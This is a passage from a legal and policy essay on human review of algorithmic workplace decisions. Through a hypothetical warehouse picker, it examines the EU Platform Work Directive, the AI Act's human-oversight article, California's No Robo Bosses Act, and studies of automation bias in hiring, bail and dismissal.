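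The directive would not protect the picker if the warehouse employed her directly, but it would if she got her shifts through a staffing app that counts as a digital labour platform. The app could flag her low score, but a person would have to decide whether to close her account or suspend it, even for a day. An automatic suspension would break this rule even if a supervisor could override it, because the software would already have made the decision.

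Article 10(5) is harder to apply to a manager who confirms every suggested suspension. It lacks the word "meaningful", and on a literal reading the manager has taken each decision. A court could use the test for token involvement that the Amsterdam appeal judges applied to Uber under the GDPR. It would have good reason to, because otherwise a platform could satisfy the rule by paying someone to approve every suggestion.

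Article 10(2) is more specific about the people who oversee a platform's systems:

- The platform must employ enough of them to oversee the systems and evaluate their effects.
- They must have the competence, training and authority for the job, including the authority to override automated decisions.
- The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise disadvantage them for doing it.

The protection against reprisals addresses a risk that training cannot remove, which is that managers may be blamed for overruling the software. A manager who keeps rejecting its suggestions may look too lenient, and if the warehouse then misses its targets, those decisions are easy to blame. The directive forbids the platform to punish the manager for them, but a manager who is passed over for promotion two years later will struggle to prove that they were the reason.

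The two paragraphs also set different requirements. Those who oversee and evaluate the systems must have training and protection, but the person who closes an account need only be "a human being". A platform could have a well-trained oversight team at headquarters and leave suspensions to untrained temporary staff. That would be difficult to defend as effective oversight, but lawmakers could have avoided the question by setting the same requirements for both groups.

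If overseers find that automated decisions have infringed someone's rights, Article 10 requires the platform to take steps to prevent a repetition and, if appropriate, to change the system or stop using it. If the app had unlawfully suspended the picker because of the conveyor, the platform might have to stop its software from counting time lost to breakdowns, as well as restoring her account.

### Oversight as product design in the AI Act

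Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively once it is in use. As the website SAIG explains, the organisation using the system must then assign competent and trained staff to oversee it. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

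The picker's manager would probably need more than a name and a score. The vendor might have to show which data produced the score, warn that the software cannot distinguish a slow worker from a broken conveyor, and provide a practical way to reject the result. Otherwise, a manager with a legal duty to decide could do little more than guess whether the score is right.

Yet Article 14 does not oblige the manager to look at the picker's case. An override like the one Amazon described could satisfy much of the article if supervisors understood the system and had the authority to use the override. The Act makes human control possible and leaves it to other laws to require a human decision.

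The Act doesn't require human confirmation before a dismissal, but the same article shows that EU lawmakers could have gone further. For certain systems that identify people by their biometric features, paragraph 5 forbids the user to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Compliance with Article 14 is also difficult to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* points out that traditional methods, such as checklists, do not easily capture effective oversight. An inspector can see whether the screen has a "reject" button, but it is much harder to establish whether a manager stays alert to their tendency to trust the score after six months of mostly correct scores.

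### California's No Robo Bosses Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, into law on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. A California State Senate press release had described it as the first such law in the United States. Kobie's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) quotes the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, as saying that AI systems had been "prone to errors, bias, and misjudgments". According to LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026), legislators amended the bill eight times, so many descriptions of it no longer match the law.

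The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) covers any computational process based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation. The process must help with or replace human discretion and materially affect people. The text excludes calculators and databases. The picker's employer might argue that software measuring items per hour is only a calculator because it does simple division. That argument weakens once the software ranks her against her colleagues and recommends dismissal.

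An employer's duties then depend on how far it relied on the system:

- An employer may not rely **solely** on a system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
- If it relies **primarily** on a system's output, it must have a human corroborate the decision and must notify the employee.
- If it relies on the output to a lesser degree, it has neither of these duties.

The Act defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". Employers' lawyers had complained about the same omission in an earlier bill, SB 7. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* noted that employers had no clear guidance on where sole reliance ended and primary reliance began. The boundary between primary and lesser reliance may cause more trouble, because an employer that stays below it avoids both the check and the notice.

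#### What the manager has to corroborate

If the software dismissed the picker on its own, the warehouse would break the law. If the manager relies mainly on the score, they must corroborate the decision with the data behind the score "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". The Act's examples are managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses.

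CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that a manager will need to consult these sources. This is prudent, but the Act allows the manager to use the system's own data instead. The picker's manager could open the scanner log, confirm that she handled 82 items an hour and stop there, even though the log that supports her score contains nothing about the conveyor.

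This weakens the bar on relying solely on a system. If the same data can both produce a score and corroborate it, a dismissal can lawfully rest on the system alone, as long as a person has looked at it. SmarterArticles reasonably asks what a human decision amounts to when the human checks a machine's result against the machine's own numbers. It is less fair in suggesting that California has written Amazon's override into law, because an override lets the supervisor choose whether to step in, whereas the Act requires a person to check every case in which the employer relies primarily on the system.

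The Act also bars the employer from using the output to discipline or dismiss the employee if the employer cannot corroborate it or the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". A manager who has heard about the conveyor and calls the score misleading therefore blocks its use, even if a superior disagrees. But the Act does not require the reviewer to have any particular training, time or independence, and unlike Article 10(2) of the Platform Work Directive, it contains no protection specifically for reviewers.

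The picker could still lose her job. Employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so the warehouse could dismiss her without relying on the score, as long as it broke no other law. Losing the score as evidence would hurt the employer more in European countries that require a valid reason for dismissal.

#### Notice, proof and penalties

When the employer tells the picker that she has lost her job, it must also give her a separate notice, written plainly and in the language it normally uses with staff. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must name someone she can contact about the decision and about her right to a description of the data the system used on her. It must also state that the employer may not retaliate against her for exercising her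 rights.

An employer that sends this notice admits that the system was the primary basis for its decision, so it may prefer to describe the score as one factor among several and send nothing. To counter this, the Act shifts the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps a worker who already suspects that software was involved, but without a notice she may not suspect it.

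The rule on proof also seems to retain wording from an earlier draft. It applies once someone shows that a system was behind a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although legislators had removed deactivation from the rest of the Act. It then mentions termination. An employer might argue that the rule does not cover a non-disciplinary dismissal, but this would be hard to sustain in the picker's case, since missing a target is a typical reason for discipline.

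Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. If a warehouse skipped the check in 50 dismissals a year, and each counted as one violation, it would owe $25,000 a year, which a large company could treat as an ordinary business expense. Other remedies may deter such a company more. The state's Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief while investigating, courts can award punitive damages and legal fees, and CDF Labor Law also mentions reinstatement. Earlier versions of the bill would have let workers sue for damages, but the enacted version leaves enforcement to the Commissioner and public prosecutors. A worker's chances of getting a remedy therefore depend on whether they take up her case.

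A union can agree to waive the Act, but only explicitly and in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management. The Act also exempts some aviation and defence work that federal law or contracts govern.

#### The bill Newsom vetoed

A year earlier, the California Legislature had passed a broader bill, *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025). It would also have required employers to tell workers about a system at least 30 days before first using it and to keep a list of all systems in use. Job applicants would have received a notice too.

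| | SB 7 (vetoed in 2025) | SB 947 (signed in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions that need a human | Discipline, dismissal, deactivation | Discipline, dismissal |
| Notice before first use | At least 30 days | None |
| Human's task after primary reliance | Review the output and gather other relevant information, if any | Corroborate the decision with the system's data or other information |
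| Output that fails the check | No express rule | Employer may not use it |
| Access to the worker's data | Copy of the last 12 months | Description on request |
| Proof | No special rule | Employer must prove compliance once use of a system is shown |

In his veto message, Newsom shared the concern that unregulated systems can harm workers in some cases, Ogletree Deakins reported. But he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to "even the most innocuous tools", and to the bill's failure to address misuse directly, according to HR Dive. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) notes that he also thought, without elaborating, that forthcoming state privacy regulations already partly covered employers' use of AI.

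The complaint about notices had some merit. SB 7 covered systems that affected schedules, tasks, pay or training, and a worker who receives a notice about each one may soon stop reading them. But the notice before use would also have told the picker that software was scoring her, before the score did her any harm. Under SB 947, she may learn about the score only when she is dismissed, and only if the employer admits that it relied primarily on it. Larger businesses may still have to inform her under the state's privacy rules, which SB 947 leaves in place.

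The new bill met the governor's objections mostly by dropping provisions. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) reports that it omitted the advance notice from the start but added a ban on systems meant to predict employees' behaviour. Most of that ban was later dropped too. The bill still covered deactivation in June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), but the final version does not. The rule against using an output that fails the check is new, however, and it answers the complaint about misuse better than anything in SB 7.

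Employers remained opposed. The California Chamber of Commerce cited compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The costs are real for small firms, since the Act has no minimum number of employees. But checking a log before dismissing someone takes minutes, and the check isn't required when software is only a minor factor in the decision.

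California also differs from the Oxford group on where a human is needed, because it includes discipline. A manager must corroborate the picker's automatic warnings as well as her dismissal if they are based primarily on the software. This keeps unchecked findings from accumulating in her file, but it also creates more checks, which makes it more tempting to approve them all unread. The best compromise may be to let software issue warnings but not count them towards a later dismissal until a person has confirmed them.

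### Fewer shifts instead of a dismissal

The main objection to a targeted ban is that an employer can get rid of someone without dismissing her. The software might cut the picker's hours from 36 a week to 12, or lower her pay, until she resigns. Nobody has decided to end her employment, so there is no dismissal decision for a human to make.

Ordinary employment law partly protects workers against this tactic. In the United Kingdom, for example, an employee who resigns because of a serious breach of contract can claim that the employer in effect dismissed her. But workers with no guaranteed hours, who are the most exposed to the tactic, may have no such claim, because cutting their hours may not breach their contracts.

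The Platform Work Directive deals with the objection best. Recital 46, which explains the directive but is not binding by itself, counts any limit on a person's ability to work through an account, including limits on access to assignments, as a restriction. A human would have to decide whether to bar the picker from most of the staffing app's shifts because of her score. For the same requirement to apply to a deep pay cut, she would have to argue that the cut was a decision of "equivalent detriment".

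This wide reading cannot extend to every assignment, though. Whenever an app offers a shift to one person, it withholds that shift from others. A human who had to approve each offer would approve thousands a day. Courts will probably have to distinguish a limit imposed on a particular person from the ordinary results of matching workers to shifts. Software can blur that distinction by moving someone down the ranking a little each week without barring her from anything.

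California's Act covers fewer of these cases. A cut in hours imposed as a punishment for a low score could count as discipline, a term the Act does not define. But if the program sets hours from scores, sales forecasts and availability together, the employer can call the result scheduling. A California Legislature analysis of the March 2026 version describes a limit on using data about individual workers to set pay, but the enacted text has no such limit. The limit might not have helped the picker anyway, because the draft made an exception for data directly related to the tasks a worker was hired to perform, which includes her picking speed.

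A ban on automated dismissal could even make the problem worse by giving employers a reason to prefer the route that needs no human decision. This incentive is weak if a manager can do the check in five minutes, but it grows as the law requires a more thorough check. Still, the objection does not justify leaving dismissals to software, because many employers do dismiss people outright, and for those workers a human decision may be the last chance to correct a mistake.

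Lawmakers could narrow the gap by defining some cuts as equivalent to dismissal. They might require a human decision before software reduces anyone's hours or pay by more than, say, a third within two months. This threshold would make it clear when a human must decide and keep the number of decisions manageable. But an employer could stay just below it, and a picker who lost one hour a week would not reach it. Someone would notice her loss only by comparing her hours with her colleagues' over most of a year.

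## Whether human decision-makers correct algorithmic recommendations

A law can require a manager to review the warehouse picker's case before she loses her job, but the review may not save it. The manager has to notice that 82 items an hour may be misleading, find out what happened at her station, have the authority to reject the software's recommendation, and not expect to suffer for rejecting it. If any of these four conditions fails, the mistake stands. If each were met in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the others, managers would correct only about 41 per cent of mistakes.

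Most experiments test whether people notice errors in recommendations and know what the better decision would be, and many concern hiring. They show that people follow bad recommendations but also reject good ones, so trusting computers too much is only part of the problem.

### Noticing a mistake

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States screen job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. Participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people for interview. Four of the candidates were about equally well qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, which helped to hide the purpose of the study. Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

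Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants showed no significant preference for either group. When the AI recommended only White candidates for well-paid jobs, participants chose mostly White candidates 90 per cent of the time. When it recommended only candidates from the other group, participants chose mostly those candidates about as often. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled on how real language models had ranked such CVs, participants' choices matched its recommendations almost exactly.

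Scepticism did not reliably protect people from biased recommendations. Some participants said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them. Their choices changed by only 4 per cent on average when an extreme bias followed familiar stereotypes, with White candidates recommended for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones. When the bias was reversed, their choices changed by 49 per cent, so they seem to have resisted the kind of discrimination they already knew about.

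The experiment probably exaggerates how far a recruiter would follow a bad recommendation. The four candidates were equally good, so participants could use the AI's recommendation as a tie-breaker without choosing a worse candidate. A recruiter might resist a recommendation that favoured a clearly weaker person. But the design also shows why bias is so hard to notice. Each choice was defensible on its own, and the pattern appeared only across hundreds of them, so someone who reviews one application at a time may see no sign of it.

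Other experiments used errors that a reviewer could have found in the individual case. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. According to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, the experts were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, and they more often let an unfairly harsh grade stand if they thought it came from AI. They could see the work and knew how to mark it, so the difference came from the label.

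Doctors did no better than laypeople in a similar test that DHInsights describes. They had to decide whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. In one version, patients recovered just as often without the treatment. The doctors missed the error even though they could see the recovery data.

The picker's manager is in a worse position than the teachers or doctors to correct the recommendation. The picker did handle 82 items an hour, and nothing on the manager's screen shows that a broken conveyor slowed her down.

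### Knowing the right answer

In an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, researchers told participants about the bias. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional made twelve decisions, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well.

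About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a "generic" AI that took both into account and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but their bias by nationality did not decrease. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women despite the warning. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

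Yet they did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software, rather than automation bias.

These findings are compatible. The professionals ignored much of the advice but did not selectively reject the discriminatory part. A weak influence in the same direction across thousands of choices was enough to change who got the jobs and loans. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that people are correcting a system, because they may be overriding it in the wrong cases.

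Bail decisions in American courts suggest that people often do worse than an algorithm when they override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that this was true of 90 per cent of judges, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. In sentencing, according to the review *Man and machine* (2026), Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from algorithmic advice varied with the defendant's race, age, employment and marital status. Some of these facts can be relevant to a sentence, but the pattern gives little reason to think that judges were only correcting the algorithm's errors.

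Managers have a similar record in hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues of 15 service-sector firms, in which managers who made exceptions more often made worse hires on average. This is only an association, and the review warns against concluding that less discretion is always better. Still, the finding is a problem for a law that relies on managers to make exceptions.

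Some algorithmic recommendations can't be checked against an agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider an overseer who must protect job applicants from discrimination. The vendor may have built its system around a statistical measure of fairness, while EU discrimination law depends more on context and on what judges find persuasive. The overseer has to apply the law but cannot look up the correct outcome for each case. This also makes it difficult to prove that automation bias caused the overseer to make a wrong decision.

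The picker's case is easier because someone in the maintenance department knows the relevant fact about the conveyor. The picker's manager needs a reason to ask and enough time to do it.

### Effort and blame

A manager may follow the software even when they could do better themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show with a simple model why this can be rational. Let *a* be the chance that the software is right and *h* the chance that the person would be right after working out the answer independently. Let *c* be the cost of that effort, and *s* the difference it makes to the person whether the decision is right or wrong. Following the software is then worth *a* × *s*, while working out the answer is worth *h* × *s* − *c*. The person follows the software whenever

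*a* ≥ *h* − *c*/*s*.

Suppose the software is right in 80 per cent of dismissal cases, and a manager who investigates would be right in 95 per cent. Investigating takes an hour, which the manager values at €30. If a correct decision is worth €100 more to the manager than a wrong one, the extra accuracy is worth only €15 on average, so the manager confirms the recommendation without investigating. The manager will investigate only if a correct decision is worth over €200 more than a wrong one. The picker may lose a year's wages, but her loss influences this choice only to the extent that it matters to the manager. Better training may make investigations more accurate, but it will not help much if a wrong dismissal has no consequences for the manager.

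The model assumes that people correctly judge their own abilities and the software's, but they often don't. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when an AI was confident. But they gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own evidence.

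Holstein and colleagues tried changing the incentive in an experiment in which 180 people identified distorted images with the help of an AI. One group earned a fixed amount for each correct answer. The others earned less for each correct answer but received a bonus if they solved an image correctly on their own. When the bonus applied to every image, participants pursued it at the expense of accuracy. When it applied only to images on which the AI's confidence was low, they relied less on bad advice, and people and AI together performed better. An employer could apply the idea without paying bonuses, for instance by reserving extra review time for uncertain cases. That would require software that can identify uncertain cases, and software that does not record conveyor breakdowns might assign high confidence to a wrong judgment about the picker.

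Decision-makers may also lose pay for correctly overriding a recommendation. Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam ran a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers could follow an AI recommendation or use their own judgement, and managers then set their bonuses. According to Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025), the managers paid less to people who departed from the advice, even when doing so led to a better decision. A supervisor in the warehouse could reasonably conclude that following the score is safer.

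Employers can get this result without threatening anyone. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the European professionals, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants saw themselves as representing their employer. They put the company's interests before their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether earlier decisions had turned out well. Without feedback, a manager who wrongly dismisses good workers may never find out.

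### Three critiques of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued from such findings that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed systems easier to adopt, because officials can answer any complaint about accuracy by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

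Green and Yiling Chen had earlier tested such arrangements in a 2019 experiment, which *Man and machine* summarises. People who saw an algorithm's risk predictions made more accurate forecasts than people who did not, but they were still considerably less accurate than the algorithm alone.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and then produce evidence that people can oversee it. The warehouse would have to show, before it scored anyone, that its managers usually catch cases like the picker's. This demands more than any of the laws on dismissal, which require a person to be involved but don't require evidence that the person makes a difference. The proposal is also harder to apply to private employers than Green's argument about legitimacy, because it relies on the public to review an agency's evidence,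 and a warehouse doesn't answer to voters. Workers' representatives might review the evidence instead, if the law let them see it.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price trace the problem to unclear expectations. Their term "MABA-MABA trap" describes the belief that adding a person combines human and machine strengths. A person may be there to correct errors, justify the outcome, treat someone with dignity, take responsibility or slow things down. Lawmakers seldom specify which of these they want, and each calls for a different arrangement. A manager who is supposed to catch errors needs the maintenance records. One who is supposed to treat the picker with respect needs to talk to her, and one who is supposed to answer for the dismissal should be senior enough to change the target. The manager with the "confirm" button can do none of this, although the employer may say the arrangement serves every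 purpose.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human in the loop to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When a complex system fails, the blame falls on the nearest person, which protects the system and the company behind it. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators believed a valve had closed because a light in the control room went out. The light showed only that the system had sent the order to close the valve, but early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

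The picker's manager could end up in the same position. The manager has two minutes for each case and sees a score that leaves out the conveyor, yet a court could later ask why they confirmed the dismissal. Employers generally remain liable for what their managers do, so the picker would still have her claim, but the employer might discipline the manager and keep the software. The European rule that protects overseers from reprisals for doing their job does not clearly protect someone who did it badly under impossible conditions.

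### When people improve on the software

Much of this evidence compares people with an algorithm that works reasonably well. That is the wrong test for the picker, whose score is misleading for a reason the software cannot detect. Correcting her score depends on whether people have information that the software lacks, and whether they use it.

The other 10 per cent of bail judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues suggest that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and reacted less to dramatic events. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that background information about patients also improved radiologists' performance, whereas an AI's predictions did not on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their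 own observations.

Giving people the final say does not always make decisions worse. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank in which bankers had the final say over AI investment advice. The results did not confirm the fear that they would override it inefficiently. In a hiring experiment described in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), participants often overrode the algorithm for engineering candidates, and were right to do so.

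The most relevant workplace evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 searches for candidates between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, software recommended 100 people, and a recruiter could look through the list or skip it and search the database directly. Recruiters did not see names, photos or gender. The study compared women's chances of being contacted with men's as a ratio, where 1 means equal chances.

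| How candidates were selected | Women's chances relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations, without a recruiter | 0.699 |
| Recruiter alone | 0.813 |
| Recruiter using the recommendations and their own searches | 0.854 |
| – of these, candidates taken from the recommended list | 0.791 |
| – of these, candidates found in later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters who looked at the list corrected part of its bias, but the candidates they took from it were still less balanced than those recruiters found without AI. The combination did best because recruiters also searched for themselves. A recruiter who could only approve or reject the software's suggestions would lose that advantage, as would a manager deciding on dismissals who sees only the names the software has flagged.

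The comparison has weaknesses. Recruiters decided for each job whether to consult the list, partly based on its apparent difficulty and industry, so the jobs in the two groups may differ. Equal contact rates also do not show that recruiters chose the best people, and Jobindex does not know who was hired. Kaya works for Jobindex. But the comparison covers 27 months of recruiters' ordinary work, which is rare in this field. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on oversight consists mostly of theory and controlled studies with artificial tasks.

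Some reasons for involving humans don't depend on accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects oversight with accountability and empathy as well as freedom from bias. Despite their results, Wilson and colleagues want to keep people involved in hiring because people are flexible and morally responsible. These are good reasons to let the picker speak to someone, but they don't justify calling that person a safeguard against errors.

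### From hiring to dismissal

Published experiments on automated dismissal are hard to find, so lawmakers have to infer what would happen to the picker from experiments on hiring. The inference is weakest where managers know their staff. A recruiter usually knows an applicant only from a CV and a score. The picker's supervisor may have the kind of private information that the best bail judges used. The supervisor may have worked beside her for two years, remember that she was fast before the conveyor broke, and have heard her complain about the fault.

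Knowing someone also makes it unpleasant to judge them harshly. Lin, Cheng and Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee, with an algorithm that suggested either a high or a low rating. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* reports that about 60 per cent used the algorithm when it suggested a high rating, but only 42 per cent when it suggested a low one. Reluctance to use the low rating was associated with concern about damaging the relationship with the employee, rather than with doubts about the algorithm.

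The researchers treat this leniency as a bias, which is reasonable for bonuses and promotions. Before a dismissal it may be useful, because it gives managers a reason to look for an explanation of a low score, for instance by asking the picker what went wrong. The benefit would be uneven, since a supervisor who likes her will look harder than one who doesn't. The managers in the experiment were also rating an imagined employee, which is a smaller step than dismissing a real one.

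Many people who review dismissals will not know the worker. Someone at a platform's headquarters who decides whether to close a driver's account is in much the same position as a recruiter with a stack of CVs. A human resources officer responsible for 2,000 warehouse workers may be too. The hiring experiments are probably a fair guide to how these reviewers behave.

In a ResumeTemplates.com survey of managers who use AI at work, reported by HR Dive, 58 per cent said they use it when deciding whom to fire. Ninety-one per cent said they would override a layoff recommendation if they disagreed with it, but 43 per cent said they at least occasionally let AI make layoff decisions without supervision. Managers are unlikely to disagree with recommendations they don't examine, and the experiments suggest that the software influences what people agree with.

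Review could also be more effective in dismissal than in hiring because the worker may know what the software missed. A rejected applicant usually cannot tell the recruiter this, because she does not know what the software measured. The picker knows about the conveyor, so a manager who asks her before deciding gets information that the score does not contain.

### Which legal requirements have support

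Both the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act rely on training, but the evidence for general training about bias is weak. Half the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment took an implicit association test before they screened CVs. The test, a timed sorting exercise often used in diversity training, measures how readily someone associates a group with, for example, high status. Taking it first seemed to move choices away from stereotypes by about 13 per cent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, and an explicit warning did not protect the European professionals from the generic AI.

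Teaching managers how a particular system works looks more promising, but may not have the effect that lawmakers want. In Lin, Cheng and Humphreys' experiment, some managers could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback. These managers felt they understood the algorithm better, and 63 per cent then used its low ratings. Letting managers adjust the final score had no such effect. The experiment shows that understanding makes managers more willing to accept an unwelcome rating, but not that it makes them better at recognising a wrong one.

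**Judging before seeing the recommendation** has more direct support. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), techniques that withhold the AI's answer or make people commit to their own answer first have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations. But three such techniques failed among 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, especially among those who did not enjoy thinking hard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) points out that the methods that work best also tend to annoy their users. Managers may look for ways around them. A picker's supervisor could write a short assessment of her before opening her score, but a manager at headquarters who has never met her would have no basis for one.

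*AI Watchdog* also reports that, in five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Holstein and colleagues' model would predict this. An explanation that the picker missed her target by 18 items is easy to check but useless for finding the mistake. The manager could find it in a minute if the explanation marked every interruption on her conveyor belt.

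The case for **limits on workload** is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Jobindex's recruiters contacted a more balanced group of people than those whose profiles they had only seen, which Kaya and Bogers attribute to closer scrutiny. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes, so their experiment cannot show whether more time would have helped. Careful oversight also takes longer than employers may expect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops where people oversaw an AI that graded tests. Most participants began by grading all the tests again themselves, which removed much of the time saved by using the AI. A law could reasonably set a maximum number of reviews per day, but research has not yet established what that maximum should be.

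A duty to consult independent evidence has a stronger basis, though the studies did not test it as a legal rule. Radiologists, the best bail judges and the Danish recruiters all did better with information from outside the recommendation. This is a reason to doubt California's corroboration duty, because a manager can meet it with the system's own data. For dismissals, lawmakers could require at least one source that the software did not use, such as maintenance records or a conversation with the worker.

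Adding a second reviewer is largely untested in this setting. The AI Act requires two people to verify certain biometric matches, and a similar rule could apply to dismissals. Two managers who look at the same score on the same screen will probably miss the same errors, so a second person is more likely to help if they have different information or don't know what the first one decided.

**Protection from reprisals** addresses a real problem, as managers' treatment of people who departed from AI advice in Kremer and colleagues' experiment shows. That does not establish that a legal ban would change the managers' behaviour. At present, a manager may have to write a paragraph to save the picker's job but only press a button to dismiss her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes requiring reviewers to document their reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation,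 which could make it easier to disagree.

The same book suggests auditing a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the system. Employers could also test their reviewers as Goulas and colleagues tested the teachers, by adding a few fictitious cases with known errors. If the warehouse managers confirmed nine out of ten dismissals that were due to a broken conveyor, it would be difficult to call their involvement meaningful.

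## Explanation, challenge and human review after a decision

If the manager overlooks the broken conveyor, the warehouse picker may be the only person who can still get the mistake corrected, because she knows why she averaged only 82 items an hour. But she first has to learn how the employer reached its decision, and then someone with authority has to listen to her.

EU law gives platform workers a right to an explanation and a review, and gives other workers weaker rights. Washington State, Seattle and New York City have laws on deactivation, which means closing or blocking a platform worker's account. In Seattle, most drivers who had a union's help got their accounts back, but half of them waited 111 days or longer. These results are weak evidence about drivers who never appealed.

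### Five steps from reasons to correction

Adams-Prassl and colleagues propose five rights for anyone affected by a decision that algorithmic management takes or supports. Suppose the warehouse gives the picker a formal warning for missing her target of 100 items an hour. She could then

1. get a written explanation of the facts, circumstances and reasons that led to the warning;
2. contest it;
3. discuss the facts and reasons with a competent person whom the employer has authorised, and add to them;
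4. have a person review the warning in the light of that discussion;
5. have the employer rectify it if the facts or reasons prove wrong or unlawful.

The order makes sense because the picker cannot sensibly contest a score until she knows what went into it. The discussion also lets her tell the reviewer about the conveyor breakdowns. An online form works less well because she may not realise the breakdowns matter until someone explains how the program calculates her rate.

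Employers would have to do all this only on request. Abraha, Adams-Prassl and Kelly-Lyth argued on the Oxford Law Blogs that requiring a person in every decision would undercut the value of automating decisions. If people review decisions only on request, uncontested decisions stay as fast as before.

The proposal sets no deadline for the review, does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the original decision-maker, and does not suspend the decision in the meantime. A few weeks' delay may be most of the harm for a driver locked out of an app, though it matters little for a warning.

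### Decisions that software only supports

Under the Oxford proposal, the picker would have these rights whether the software issued the warning by itself or a manager signed it after reading her score, so neither she nor her employer would gain anything by arguing over who decided. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an employer can avoid the safeguards by claiming that a manager made the decision, and the picker has little way of knowing what the manager did.

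The wider scope also fits the way mistakes happen. A faulty scanner log can lead to a wrong decision as easily when a manager decides as when a program does. The experiments on hiring suggest that the manager may well follow a bad recommendation while believing that the decision was their own.

It is unclear how little software use would count as having "supported" a decision. A manager who glances at an attendance spreadsheet before choosing whom to promote has had some support from software, so employers could face requests about almost any decision. Still, an employer that cannot explain why it warned someone has a problem whether or not it used a computer. The effort of answering requests would be easier to justify for decisions about warnings, pay and hours than for those about a single shift.

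### Wrong data, a new calculation and an invalid method

The figure of 82 items an hour could be wrong in more than one way, and each calls for a different remedy.

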